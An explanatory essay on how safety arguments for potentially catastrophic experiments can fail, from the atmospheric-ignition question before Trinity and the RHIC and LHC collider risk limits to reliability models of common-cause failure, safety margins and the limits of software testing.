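In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller, who later helped create the hydrogen bomb, asked whether the explosion could make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to react with each other. Air is mostly nitrogen, and these reactions release energy, so he wondered whether they could heat the surrounding air enough to spread through the whole atmosphere.

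Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train from Berkeley to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that both wanted further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an expert on nuclear reactions in stars, calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan).

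A later Los Alamos report, LA-602, sets out the physics in detail. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished it in August 1946, about a year after the first bomb test. They asked whether a region of very hot air would gain energy faster than it lost it. The gains come from reactions between nitrogen nuclei, which typically produce a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). The losses occur because the hot nuclei also heat the electrons around them. Electrons that swerve past nuclei emit X-rays, and air is so transparent to these that they escape without heating the air nearby. The physicists compared the two rates:

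safety factor = energy lost per second / energy produced per second.

The safety factor resembles the engineer's ratio of strength to load. If it is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out, but if it is below 1, heat builds up and the reaction can spread.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that sufficiently energetic nuclei react whenever they touch. They also assumed that every reaction releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), although some likely reactions release less.

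At moderate temperatures, the safety factor is very large. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so very few collide hard enough to react, while the electrons are already radiating a lot of energy. As the temperature rises, more nuclei overcome the repulsion, and energy production gets closer to the losses. Just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees, the safety factor is down to about 1.6. Air that hot would still cool, because it would lose about 1.6 units of energy for every unit it produced. But if the true production rate were more than 60% higher than the physicists assumed, the air would heat up instead.

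No real bomb comes close to producing the conditions to which the safety factor of 1.6 applies. The alpha particles would travel about 57 metres through the air, so their energy would leak away unless the bomb heated a ball of air of roughly that radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. In practice, at most about 1% would. Since the first bomb fissioned about one kilogram, a dangerous bomb would have to be roughly 100 million times as powerful. Even then, X-rays crossing such a large volume would pick up energy from the hot electrons and carry it away, cooling the air further.

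Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the three physicists still mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They thought more work was highly desirable, because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to take the missing measurements. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei reacted less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered.

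### What physicists knew before the first test

LA-602 was written after Trinity, the first bomb test, which took place in July 1945, so it could not have reassured anyone there. Bethe had made his own calculation in 1942, and he told Horgan that it was "absolutely clear" before the test that the air would not ignite. He also credited Konopinski with much better calculations at Los Alamos, but did not date them.

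The physicists lacked measurements, and without them, according to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody could call ignition impossible. Teller wrote in October 1945 that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing that the hydrogen bomb was safe, so he may have exaggerated the contrast.

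At the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe worried only that the bomb might fizzle, because he had helped design the device that started its chain reaction. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited because the flash lasted much longer than he expected.

In March 1946, Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The air or water around a bomb reaches only about a million degrees, because the explosion also heats the bomb's casing and other inert parts. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 times as hot. Even there, hydrogen and carbon react so slowly that the Sun would need several million years to use up its carbon. If the common elements in air and water could react rapidly at such temperatures, the stars would have consumed them or would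 give off far more energy.

Bethe treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because estimates of their internal temperatures also depend on theory. He considered existing bombs safe by enormous margins, but he wanted physicists to check again before testing any improved bomb.

### Compton's three in a million

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account, in *The American Weekly*, of a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton had said he would stop the project if calculations showed more than about a three-in-a-million chance of vaporising the Earth. She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the project continued.

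If this is true, Compton had a definite risk cutoff. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. But Buck also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending humanity, which suggests a cutoff of zero.

The probability of three in a million has no obvious source. The energy balance gives a ratio of losses to gains, and a safety factor, whether 1.6 or 1,000, can't be converted into a probability without an estimate of how likely the inputs are to be wrong. Kent found no basis in LA-602 for deriving a numerical risk.

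Bethe rejected the figure in 1976, after a professor of radiation physics repeated it in the *Bulletin*. He said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. In 2000, Bethe gave Kent a different explanation through an intermediary, suggesting that Compton had made up the number on the spot. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck's article, even though it made him look willing to gamble with humanity.

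Bethe knew the physics far better than Buck did, but he was not at her interview, and his two explanations blame different people. The number is therefore no evidence of the real risk of ignition, and only weak evidence of what risk Compton would have accepted. Horgan's retelling also changes it to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, writes that the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons (the energy of six million tons of TNT), but the bomb produced 15. Its fuel contained two kinds of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers expected only the lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion, but the lithium-7 also turned into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and more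 than doubled the yield.

The unexpected fallout caused serious radiation exposure for more than 1,000 people. It also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons and classify the error as a failure of the model. The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model of the explosion left out an important reaction, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

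An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would more than cancel a safety factor of 1.6. It would make no practical difference to the ignition question, because real bombs were too small by a factor of about 100 million. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also deliberately exaggerated the reactions they feared, whereas Bravo's designers wanted an accurate yield and left out a reaction they thought unimportant.

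We can't infer how often expert calculations fail from one famous mistake, especially one people remember because it went wrong. But experts have made few predictions of this kind with so much at stake, so after Bravo it is hard to believe that such models fail only once in a million times.

### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

In 1999, newspapers and magazines began to ask whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, could destroy the Earth. RHIC was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The main worry was strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If small, negatively charged lumps of it, called strangelets, could exist and survive, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it consumed the planet. Most physicists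 found the theoretical arguments against this convincing, but they also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

Evidence on whether colliders could create dangerous strangelets came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, sometimes with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions created dangerous strangelets at all often, the Moon would no longer exist. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used the same kind of argument in 1983 to address the fear that a collision could make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state.

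When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, anything it creates keeps moving fast and may break up or pass through without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave a strangelet moving slowly, which could make it more dangerous. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, and newly forming stars would absorb them and later explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, so they can put an upper limit on how often strangelets form.

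Dar's group calculated that the chance of RHIC rapidly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was less than 2×10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Wit Busza and colleagues, who reviewed the danger for Brookhaven, derived other limits from the survival of the Moon. The table gives their revised limits and the expected number of deaths if the true risk were equal to each limit, assuming a world population of six billion.

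| Basis of the limit | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding stars (Dar's main figure) | 2×10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2×10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| The Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2×10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

### Kent's objection

Dar's group called their limit safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by the world's population, which gives 120 expected deaths, and asked whether the authorities would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill that many people. He thinks they plainly would not have. He argues that a rational society should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the same expected number of certain deaths, so a risk as high as the limit would also be unacceptable. Álvaro de Rújula, who led a panel on the question at the European laboratory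 CERN, called it absurd to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Kent's figure of 120 deaths is based on the limit, which is the largest risk that the astronomical evidence cannot exclude. He does not claim that RHIC would kill that many people, and he accepts that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. He objects to treating the limit as sufficient reassurance on its own. He seems clearly right about this, since a limit is reassuring only if people would accept a risk that high.

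Some of the original statements about RHIC were mistaken. Dar's group wrote that their limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That period contains 50 million decades, each with a possible risk of one in 50 million, so the expected number of catastrophes could be as high as one. The chance of surviving the whole period would then be about 37%.

Busza's group first calculated a risk of up to about one in 10,000 on their most cautious assumptions, and said this left a comfortable margin of error. Kent suspects they misread a calculation like this one. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. When the expected number is n, the probability that none appears is e⁻ⁿ. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be at most e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, so its survival rules out near-certain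 disaster. But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be about one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival would be no surprise.

The figures in the table also use an expected number of one. 95% confidence would require an expected number of about three, since e⁻³ is about 5%, and would triple the limits based on the Moon. The most cautious of these limits would then allow about 180,000 expected deaths.

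After Kent's criticism, Busza's group revised their calculations and removed the reassuring descriptions. They stressed that the theoretical arguments were convincing without the limits. Kent accepts that this position may be defensible, but Brookhaven had presented a different case to the public, and he knew of no effort to get the project approved again on the revised one.

Kent's paper, which is about mistakes in safety calculations, also contained one. The journal version and earlier drafts gave the most cautious limit as 120,000 deaths, twice the correct figure of 60,000. The error went uncorrected for more than ten years, until a reader questioned the figures and Kent corrected it in July 2015. It does not affect his conclusion.

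Other objections concern values. Kent counts only people alive today. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, each living for a century, extinction would mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives, and a risk of 2×10⁻⁸ would correspond to two billion expected deaths. Kent admits that this calculation is crude and that people disagree about whether future lives count this way.

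Some physicists suggested accepting any risk lower than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Dar's main limit comes to two in a billion a year, so it would narrowly fail this test. Kent rejects the test anyway, because natural deaths do not entitle an industry to kill more people. RHIC could have benefits, and Kent agrees that benefits can justify a risk, but they cannot make it negligible, and the public had heard that it was negligible.

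### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these limits depend on the reasoning behind them being correct. The chance of argument failure, an error in the theory, model or calculation, can matter more than the risk that the argument was meant to measure. Ord and colleagues use basic probability to account for this. They multiply the chance that the argument is sound by the chance of catastrophe if it is, do the same for an unsound argument, and add the two results. In their example, a report estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. This raises the overall chance to about one in a million. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been wrong.

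The formula barely changes estimates of ordinary risks. If a report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts about its argument would leave the total at almost exactly 10%.

Error rates in other fields give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get drug doses wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, and about 11% of the statistical results in one sample of papers contained mistakes. These fields are quite unlike particle physics, and many of the errors probably did not change the conclusions. Still, the figures show that careful people make mistakes far more often than once in a billion times.

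Longer arguments have more places for mistakes. Dar's paper takes around 30 steps to reach its limit on the risk of catastrophe. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. That possibility would add more to the risk than the limit itself unless the chance of catastrophe, given a mistake, was below about one in 150,000.

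That last probability is the hardest to estimate. An argument can be wrong even though its conclusion is true, so a misplaced minus sign in a safety report does not show that strangelets exist. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine near Geneva, they suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only one chance in 10,000 of being wrong. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of catastrophe given an error would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without a separate argument.

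A physicist who considers dangerous black holes extremely implausible could reasonably choose a figure far below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues do not refute this, but they show that the physicist's confidence would then rest on a judgement that is not in the safety report.

### Evidence that only survivors can see

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. The Earth's survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because we could not have observed anything else. If natural collisions destroyed 999 of every 1,000 planets before anyone evolved on them, everyone who exists would still live on one of the surviving planets and could point to its long history as evidence that collisions are safe.

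The problem, known as an observer-selection effect, is most serious for the collapse of empty space, which would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive. Evidence from distant stars is less affected, because astronomers could live to see a strangelet destroy such a star.

Ord and colleagues report that Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect and calculated a risk from colliders of less than one in a trillion a year. Their correction relies on a model of when planets formed. If catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before there was much time for a catastrophe to happen. The Earth formed relatively late, which is evidence that such catastrophes are rare.

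This case partly supports the worry that a safety argument may be wrong, since experts had overlooked a basic flaw in an argument that Brookhaven used to justify running RHIC. But correcting the flaw did not reveal a greater danger. The new limit was about 2,000 times lower than Dar's, although it depends on different assumptions. This shows why risk assessments need to separate the chance that an argument is wrong from the chance of catastrophe if it is.

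### Using one argument to back up another

When CERN was preparing to start the LHC, critics worried that it might create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once by a process called Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this process. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore produced a safety analysis in 2008 that did not rely on it alone. Ord and colleagues divide the analysis into three arguments:

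- Several different physical theories imply that microscopic black holes would decay rapidly.
- If the black holes were stable, they would probably keep their electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the Earth's survival would count as evidence. For cosmic rays to be harmless but the LHC dangerous, black holes would have to be both stable and able to lose their charge.
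- If they were stable and neutral, some would consume the Earth so slowly that the planet would reach the end of its natural life first. Any that grew faster would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that can stop even fast-moving black holes. Astronomers observe that such stars last far too long for this to be happening.

Each argument covers the case in which the ones before it have failed. If each had one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, independently of the others, all three would fail together only once in a billion times. But as with safety valves in one factory hall, the failures may not be independent, because one mistaken idea about gravity could undermine several arguments. If the second argument had one chance in ten of failing when the first had failed, and the third had one chance in ten when both had failed, all three would fail together once in 100,000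 times, which is still 100 times less often than the first argument alone.

Kent similarly points out that the astronomical limits on strangelet risk at RHIC depend on theoretical assumptions. A surprise in the physics of strange matter could therefore undermine both those limits and the theoretical arguments against strangelets. Giddings and Mangano reduced this problem by asking what would follow if their earlier assumptions were false, which is more useful than adding another argument that makes the same assumptions.

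Experiments can provide a more independent check. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that the Oak Ridge measurements and later calculations by the physicist Lowell Wood had lowered the estimated risk of igniting the air from "one in a million" to one in many trillions. Neither number came from a formal calculation, and Teller preferred to call the final risk "none at all". But the measurements replaced a guess with data, which rechecking the original calculation could not have done.

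For future assessments, Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that teams use different theories and models. They also suggest having one group try to show that the experiment is dangerous while another tries to assess it objectively. Kent wants the limits of acceptable risk to be settled in advance and people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. Otherwise, a safety assessment can easily become a defense of a decision its sponsors have already made.

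### Would this reasoning forbid dropping a pencil?

If even a minute chance of error in a safety argument were enough to forbid an act when billions of lives are at stake, everything would be forbidden. Nobody can prove with absolute certainty that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, because any argument that it is safe might contain an error.

Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has suggested how dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two expected losses cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described specific ways it might cause a disaster, even if they consider them very unlikely.

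This reply works for the pencil but does not give a clear boundary, because people can also describe ways in which cancelling a collider might lead to deaths. Kent mentions that an experiment could lead to an unforeseen discovery of great benefit, and that the probability of this need not be small compared with the tiny risks under discussion. The formula for argument failure cannot settle whether the benefits and dangers of a particular experiment balance, because that depends on evidence about both.

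Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that people should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is really one in a million still gives

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

or about one in ten million. Even someone who thinks they are probably wrong should therefore raise the report's estimate about a hundredfold.

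## How reliability models treat backups and margins that fail together

Physicists assessing the LHC backed up one safety argument with others so that a single mistake would not undo them all. Engineers also back up pumps, valves and computer programs, and they build parts stronger than they should need to be. They use reliability models to estimate how much protection this gives, and the estimates depend heavily on how a model treats causes of failure that several safeguards share.

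### The beta-factor model

The simplest common-cause model assumes that a fraction b of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all the safeguards at once. The rest occur independently. Engineers call b the beta factor. If each safeguard fails with probability q, the shared cause strikes with probability bq, and each safeguard fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − b)q. For two safeguards,

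P(both fail) ≈ bq + [(1 − b)q]².

Suppose q is 0.01 and b is 0.1. The probability that both safeguards fail is then 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108. If their failures were independent, it would be 0.0001, so sharing a tenth of the failures makes joint failure about 11 times as likely.

A third identical safeguard hardly helps. It reduces the probability to 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.0010, because the shared cause disables all three. No number of identical safeguards can bring the probability below bq. Reducing b helps much more. If engineers cut it from 10% to 1%, perhaps by giving the safeguards separate power supplies and maintenance crews, the probability that two safeguards fail together falls to about 0.0002.

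Engineers estimate b from operating records where they can. If a type of pump has failed 100 times, and in ten of those cases the same cause also disabled its backup, b is about 0.1. But shared failures are rare, so the records often contain few examples. Even if none of the 100 failures had affected the backup, b could be as high as 0.03, since that value would produce such a record about one time in 20. Joint failure would then be four times as likely as an estimate that assumes independence. Where there are no useful records, engineers have to use a value from similar equipment or rely on judgement.

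The model also treats every shared cause as disabling all the safeguards. Nuclear risk analysts commonly use more detailed versions with separate parameters for the failure of two components, three components and so on. If only half of the shared causes that disable two safeguards also disable the third, adding the third roughly halves the probability of total failure, to about 0.0005.

A single number for b doesn't show why the failures are shared. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, point out that components fail together only if they have a common cause and something couples them to it. For example, a programming error disables two computers only if both run the faulty code and receive an input that triggers it. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) describes a method that explicitly includes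 the causes of failure in its estimates.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that uncertainties in modelling common-cause failures can also lead analysts to overestimate these failures, so more detail does not always increase the estimated danger. For instance, an analyst might group two pumps together because they look alike, even though they have little else in common.

### Situations that are hard for every safeguard

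Safeguards can also fail together when nothing has broken. Two smoke detectors may both miss a smouldering fire because such fires are hard to detect. Neither detector affects the other, and no outside event has damaged them.

Some engineers hoped to protect aircraft from software errors by having separate teams write several programs for the same task. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically that such programs won't necessarily fail independently, even if the teams never communicate.

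They imagined choosing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for the task. Each input has a difficulty, θ, which is the proportion of these programs that would fail on it. Two programs chosen separately both fail on a given input with probability θ². Averaging over all the inputs that might occur gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an input's difficulty is the probability that a separately written program fails on it. The probability that two such programs both fail on a random input is the square of the average difficulty, which is the usual independent estimate, plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Separately written programs therefore fail independently, on average, only under that condition, which Eckhardt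 and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The same formula applies to other safeguards. Suppose that 99% of situations are easy and 1% are hard, and that a typical safeguard fails with probability 0.001 in easy situations and 0.5 in hard ones.

- The average probability of failure is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006.
- The independent estimate for two safeguards is the square of this, about 0.000036.
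- The true figure is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.0025.

When one safeguard fails, there is an 83% chance that the situation is hard, so the other also fails about 42% of the time. Joint failure is therefore about 70 times as likely as it would be if the safeguards failed independently.

A beta factor of about 0.42 would give the same result for two safeguards, but the models give different results for three. In the beta-factor model, the probability that all three fail stays at about 0.0025. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, it falls to about 0.00125, because the third safeguard still works in half of the hard situations. Fitting a model to data on pairs is therefore not enough to predict how well a larger group would perform.

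Even when inputs are easy on average, failures may not be independent, because difficulty can still vary widely relative to that average. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000 and the system follows the majority. About 99% of the inputs cause no failures, but a tenth of the programs fail on the hardest one in 100,000. Getting the system's probability of failure below one in a billion takes 17 programs in this example, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

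Adding programs to a voting system can make it less reliable. If 60% of programs would give the wrong answer to a particular input, a large group of them will almost always vote for a wrong answer, while a single program would be right 40% of the time. Adding safeguards does not have this effect when only one of them needs to work, as when either of two separate channels can shut down a reactor.

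The model describes averages over all the programs that might exist, so a particular pair may do much better or worse, and could even fail on entirely different inputs. But nobody can know that they do without examining or testing them, even if separate teams wrote them. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, published a year later, also found that separately written programs failed together too often for their failures to be independent.

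### Designs with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

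P(both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two designs each fail half the time in 1% of situations and once in 1,000 times in the rest, as before, but different situations are hard for each. The probability that both fail is then about 0.000011, which is less than a third of the estimate that assumes independence and less than 1/200 of the probability for two safeguards with the same weakness.

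In this example, the advantage disappears if even one in 100 of the situations that are hard for one design is also hard for the other. If a tenth are, the probability that both fail rises to about 0.00026, seven times the estimate that assumes independence.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They expect the covariance to be positive in practice, but still recommend using different methods if the methods are equally reliable, because some difference in weaknesses is better than none. If engineers have three methods and want five programs, any one of which can do the job, then according to the theory it is better to use two methods twice and the third once than to use any method three times.

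Using different methods also has drawbacks. A second design may be so much less reliable that it fails in most of the situations where the first fails, as well as in many others. The pair could then be worse than two versions of the better design. Keeping teams apart makes it harder for them to warn each other of mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in several aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777, reasoning that it would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

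Fixing errors can reduce the benefit of having backup programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs with more similar weaknesses.

### How much protection a safety margin gives

Safety margins raise a similar problem, even for a single component. Engineers often state the margin as a safety factor, such as a strength of 1.5 times the expected load, but both the load and the strength vary. Winds change from day to day, and beams from the same factory differ in strength. A component fails when its load exceeds its strength, which can happen if the two distributions overlap.

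Suppose that loads follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, while strengths follow one with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures the spread, and about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. If load and strength are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve. Its mean is 50 and its standard deviation is

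√(10² + 15²) ≈ 18.

The component fails if this difference is below zero. Zero is about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of failure is about 0.3%.

At the same safety factor of 1.5, halving the spread in both load and strength would cut the probability of failure to about one in 70 million, while doubling it would raise the probability to about 8%. A factor that is generous for steel beams under steady loads may therefore be too small for an unfamiliar material in a changing climate.

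The one-in-70-million figure also assumes that the bell curve is accurate for very rare loads, which few people will have observed. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that something unexpected doubles the usual load, which would almost certainly make the component fail, the probability of failure is at least one in 10,000. Nearly all the risk then comes from argument failure, in this case a mistake about the shape of the curve.

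### One wrong estimate and several barriers

If the true mean load is 120 instead of 100, the expected gap between strength and load shrinks from 50 to 30, or about 1.7 standard deviations, and the component's probability of failure rises from about 0.3% to 5%. Even if the engineers do every calculation correctly and build the component exactly as planned, it will fail about 17 times as often as they expect.

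The problem is worse when several barriers depend on the same estimate. The table shows three flood barriers, each designed for a mean load of 100. It compares what happens when each barrier faces a separate, independent load with what happens when all three face the same flood. In both cases, the barriers' strengths vary independently.

| | Mean load is 100, as planned | Mean load is really 120 |
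|---|---|---|
| One barrier fails | 1 in 360 | 1 in 21 |
| All three fail, separate loads | 1 in 47 million | 1 in 9,000 |
| All three fail, same load | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 600 |

The error multiplies the probability of failure by about 17 for one barrier and by about 5,000 for three barriers with separate loads. Each barrier is weaker than its designers think, so multiplying the three failure probabilities also multiplies the errors. Even when the estimate is correct, three barriers that share a load fail together far more often than three with separate loads, because a large flood is a hard situation for all of them, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

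The engineers should also allow for uncertainty in their estimate of the mean load. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the mean is 100 and a 10% chance that it is 120. If each barrier faces a separate load, the chance that all three fail is then about one in 90,000, instead of one in 47 million. Almost all of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the mean is 120.

A larger margin can compensate for such an error. Raising the mean strength to 170 would keep each barrier's probability of failure at 0.3% even if the mean load were 120. Another remedy is a safeguard that does not depend on the load estimate, such as an evacuation plan that works however high the water rises.

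Margins are also less useful when engineers can't identify a load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers can design a structure for more stress than it will meet and expect it to cope with ordinary conditions. That reasoning assumes that a small increase in stress has a small effect. Software usually fails because of a specific combination of events, so a program that handles 1,000 messages a second may still fail on a single unusual one. Software safeguards therefore need other evidence of reliability, and testing is the obvious choice.

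### Why testing cannot prove that failures are very rare

A safeguard that fails with probability p each time people need it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests. If p is one in 1,000, this chance falls to 1% after about 4,600 tests, so testers need about that many without a failure to be 99% confident that p is no higher than one in 1,000. For one in 10,000 they need about 46,000, and for one in a billion about 4.6 billion.

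Engineers completed a test of this kind for the software that can shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The original requirement was a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand, but the regulator accepted one in 1,000 after further analysis showed that the risk would still be tolerable.

Testing is much more useful to someone whose risk cutoff is high. About 90 tests without a failure are enough to be 99% confident that a safeguard fails less than 5% of the time. But the tests have to resemble the real danger, and nobody can stage a full-scale catastrophe to test a safeguard.

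For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. Under one standard way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it runs for another s hours is

t/(t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a one in 1,000 chance of a million more.

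Prior knowledge can raise these figures, but most of the confidence then comes from that knowledge rather than from the test. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior confidence counts as extra failure-free hours. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours without failure and wants an even chance of a million more must start with confidence equivalent to 999,000 hours, so the test supplies only 0.1% of the total.

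Civil aviation authorities have set a far stricter requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is not absurdly cautious, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A computer that reliable would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 such computers at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the probability.

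Finding and fixing errors, then extrapolating from the improvement, did not make testing times practical when Butler and Finelli tried it with data on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first few errors. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 errors to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program in real time. The figures for the other five ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

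It takes so long because the errors that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one helps less. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the known errors each caused trouble only about once in 5,000 years of use. A repair can also introduce a new error, so a cautious assessor would treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests it has passed since the repair.

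Butler and Finelli acknowledge that slow systems can be easier to test. If a program receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the billion-to-one target would take only about 1.3 years. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, and checking whether each answer is right may take longer than producing it.

Testing safeguards separately does not show how often they fail together. Suppose two safeguards each pass 4,600 tests, giving 99% confidence that each fails less than once in 1,000 times. Engineers can multiply these rates to conclude that both fail together less than once in a million times only if they know that the failures are independent. Showing this directly, with the same confidence, would take 4.6 million tests of both together. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence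 for extremely reliable systems.

### What cautious reasoning can still show

Assessors can often make a weaker claim that holds under their worst assumptions. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who makes a claim about reliability without being certain of it. Suppose the expert is 99.9% sure that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 times. The worst case consistent with this is that it fails exactly that often if the expert is right, and every time if not. The probability of failure is then at most

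0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011.

The expert can therefore defend a claim of about one in 900. To defend a claim of one in a million in this way, they would have to be more than 99.9999% sure of it, and few experts could justify that much confidence.

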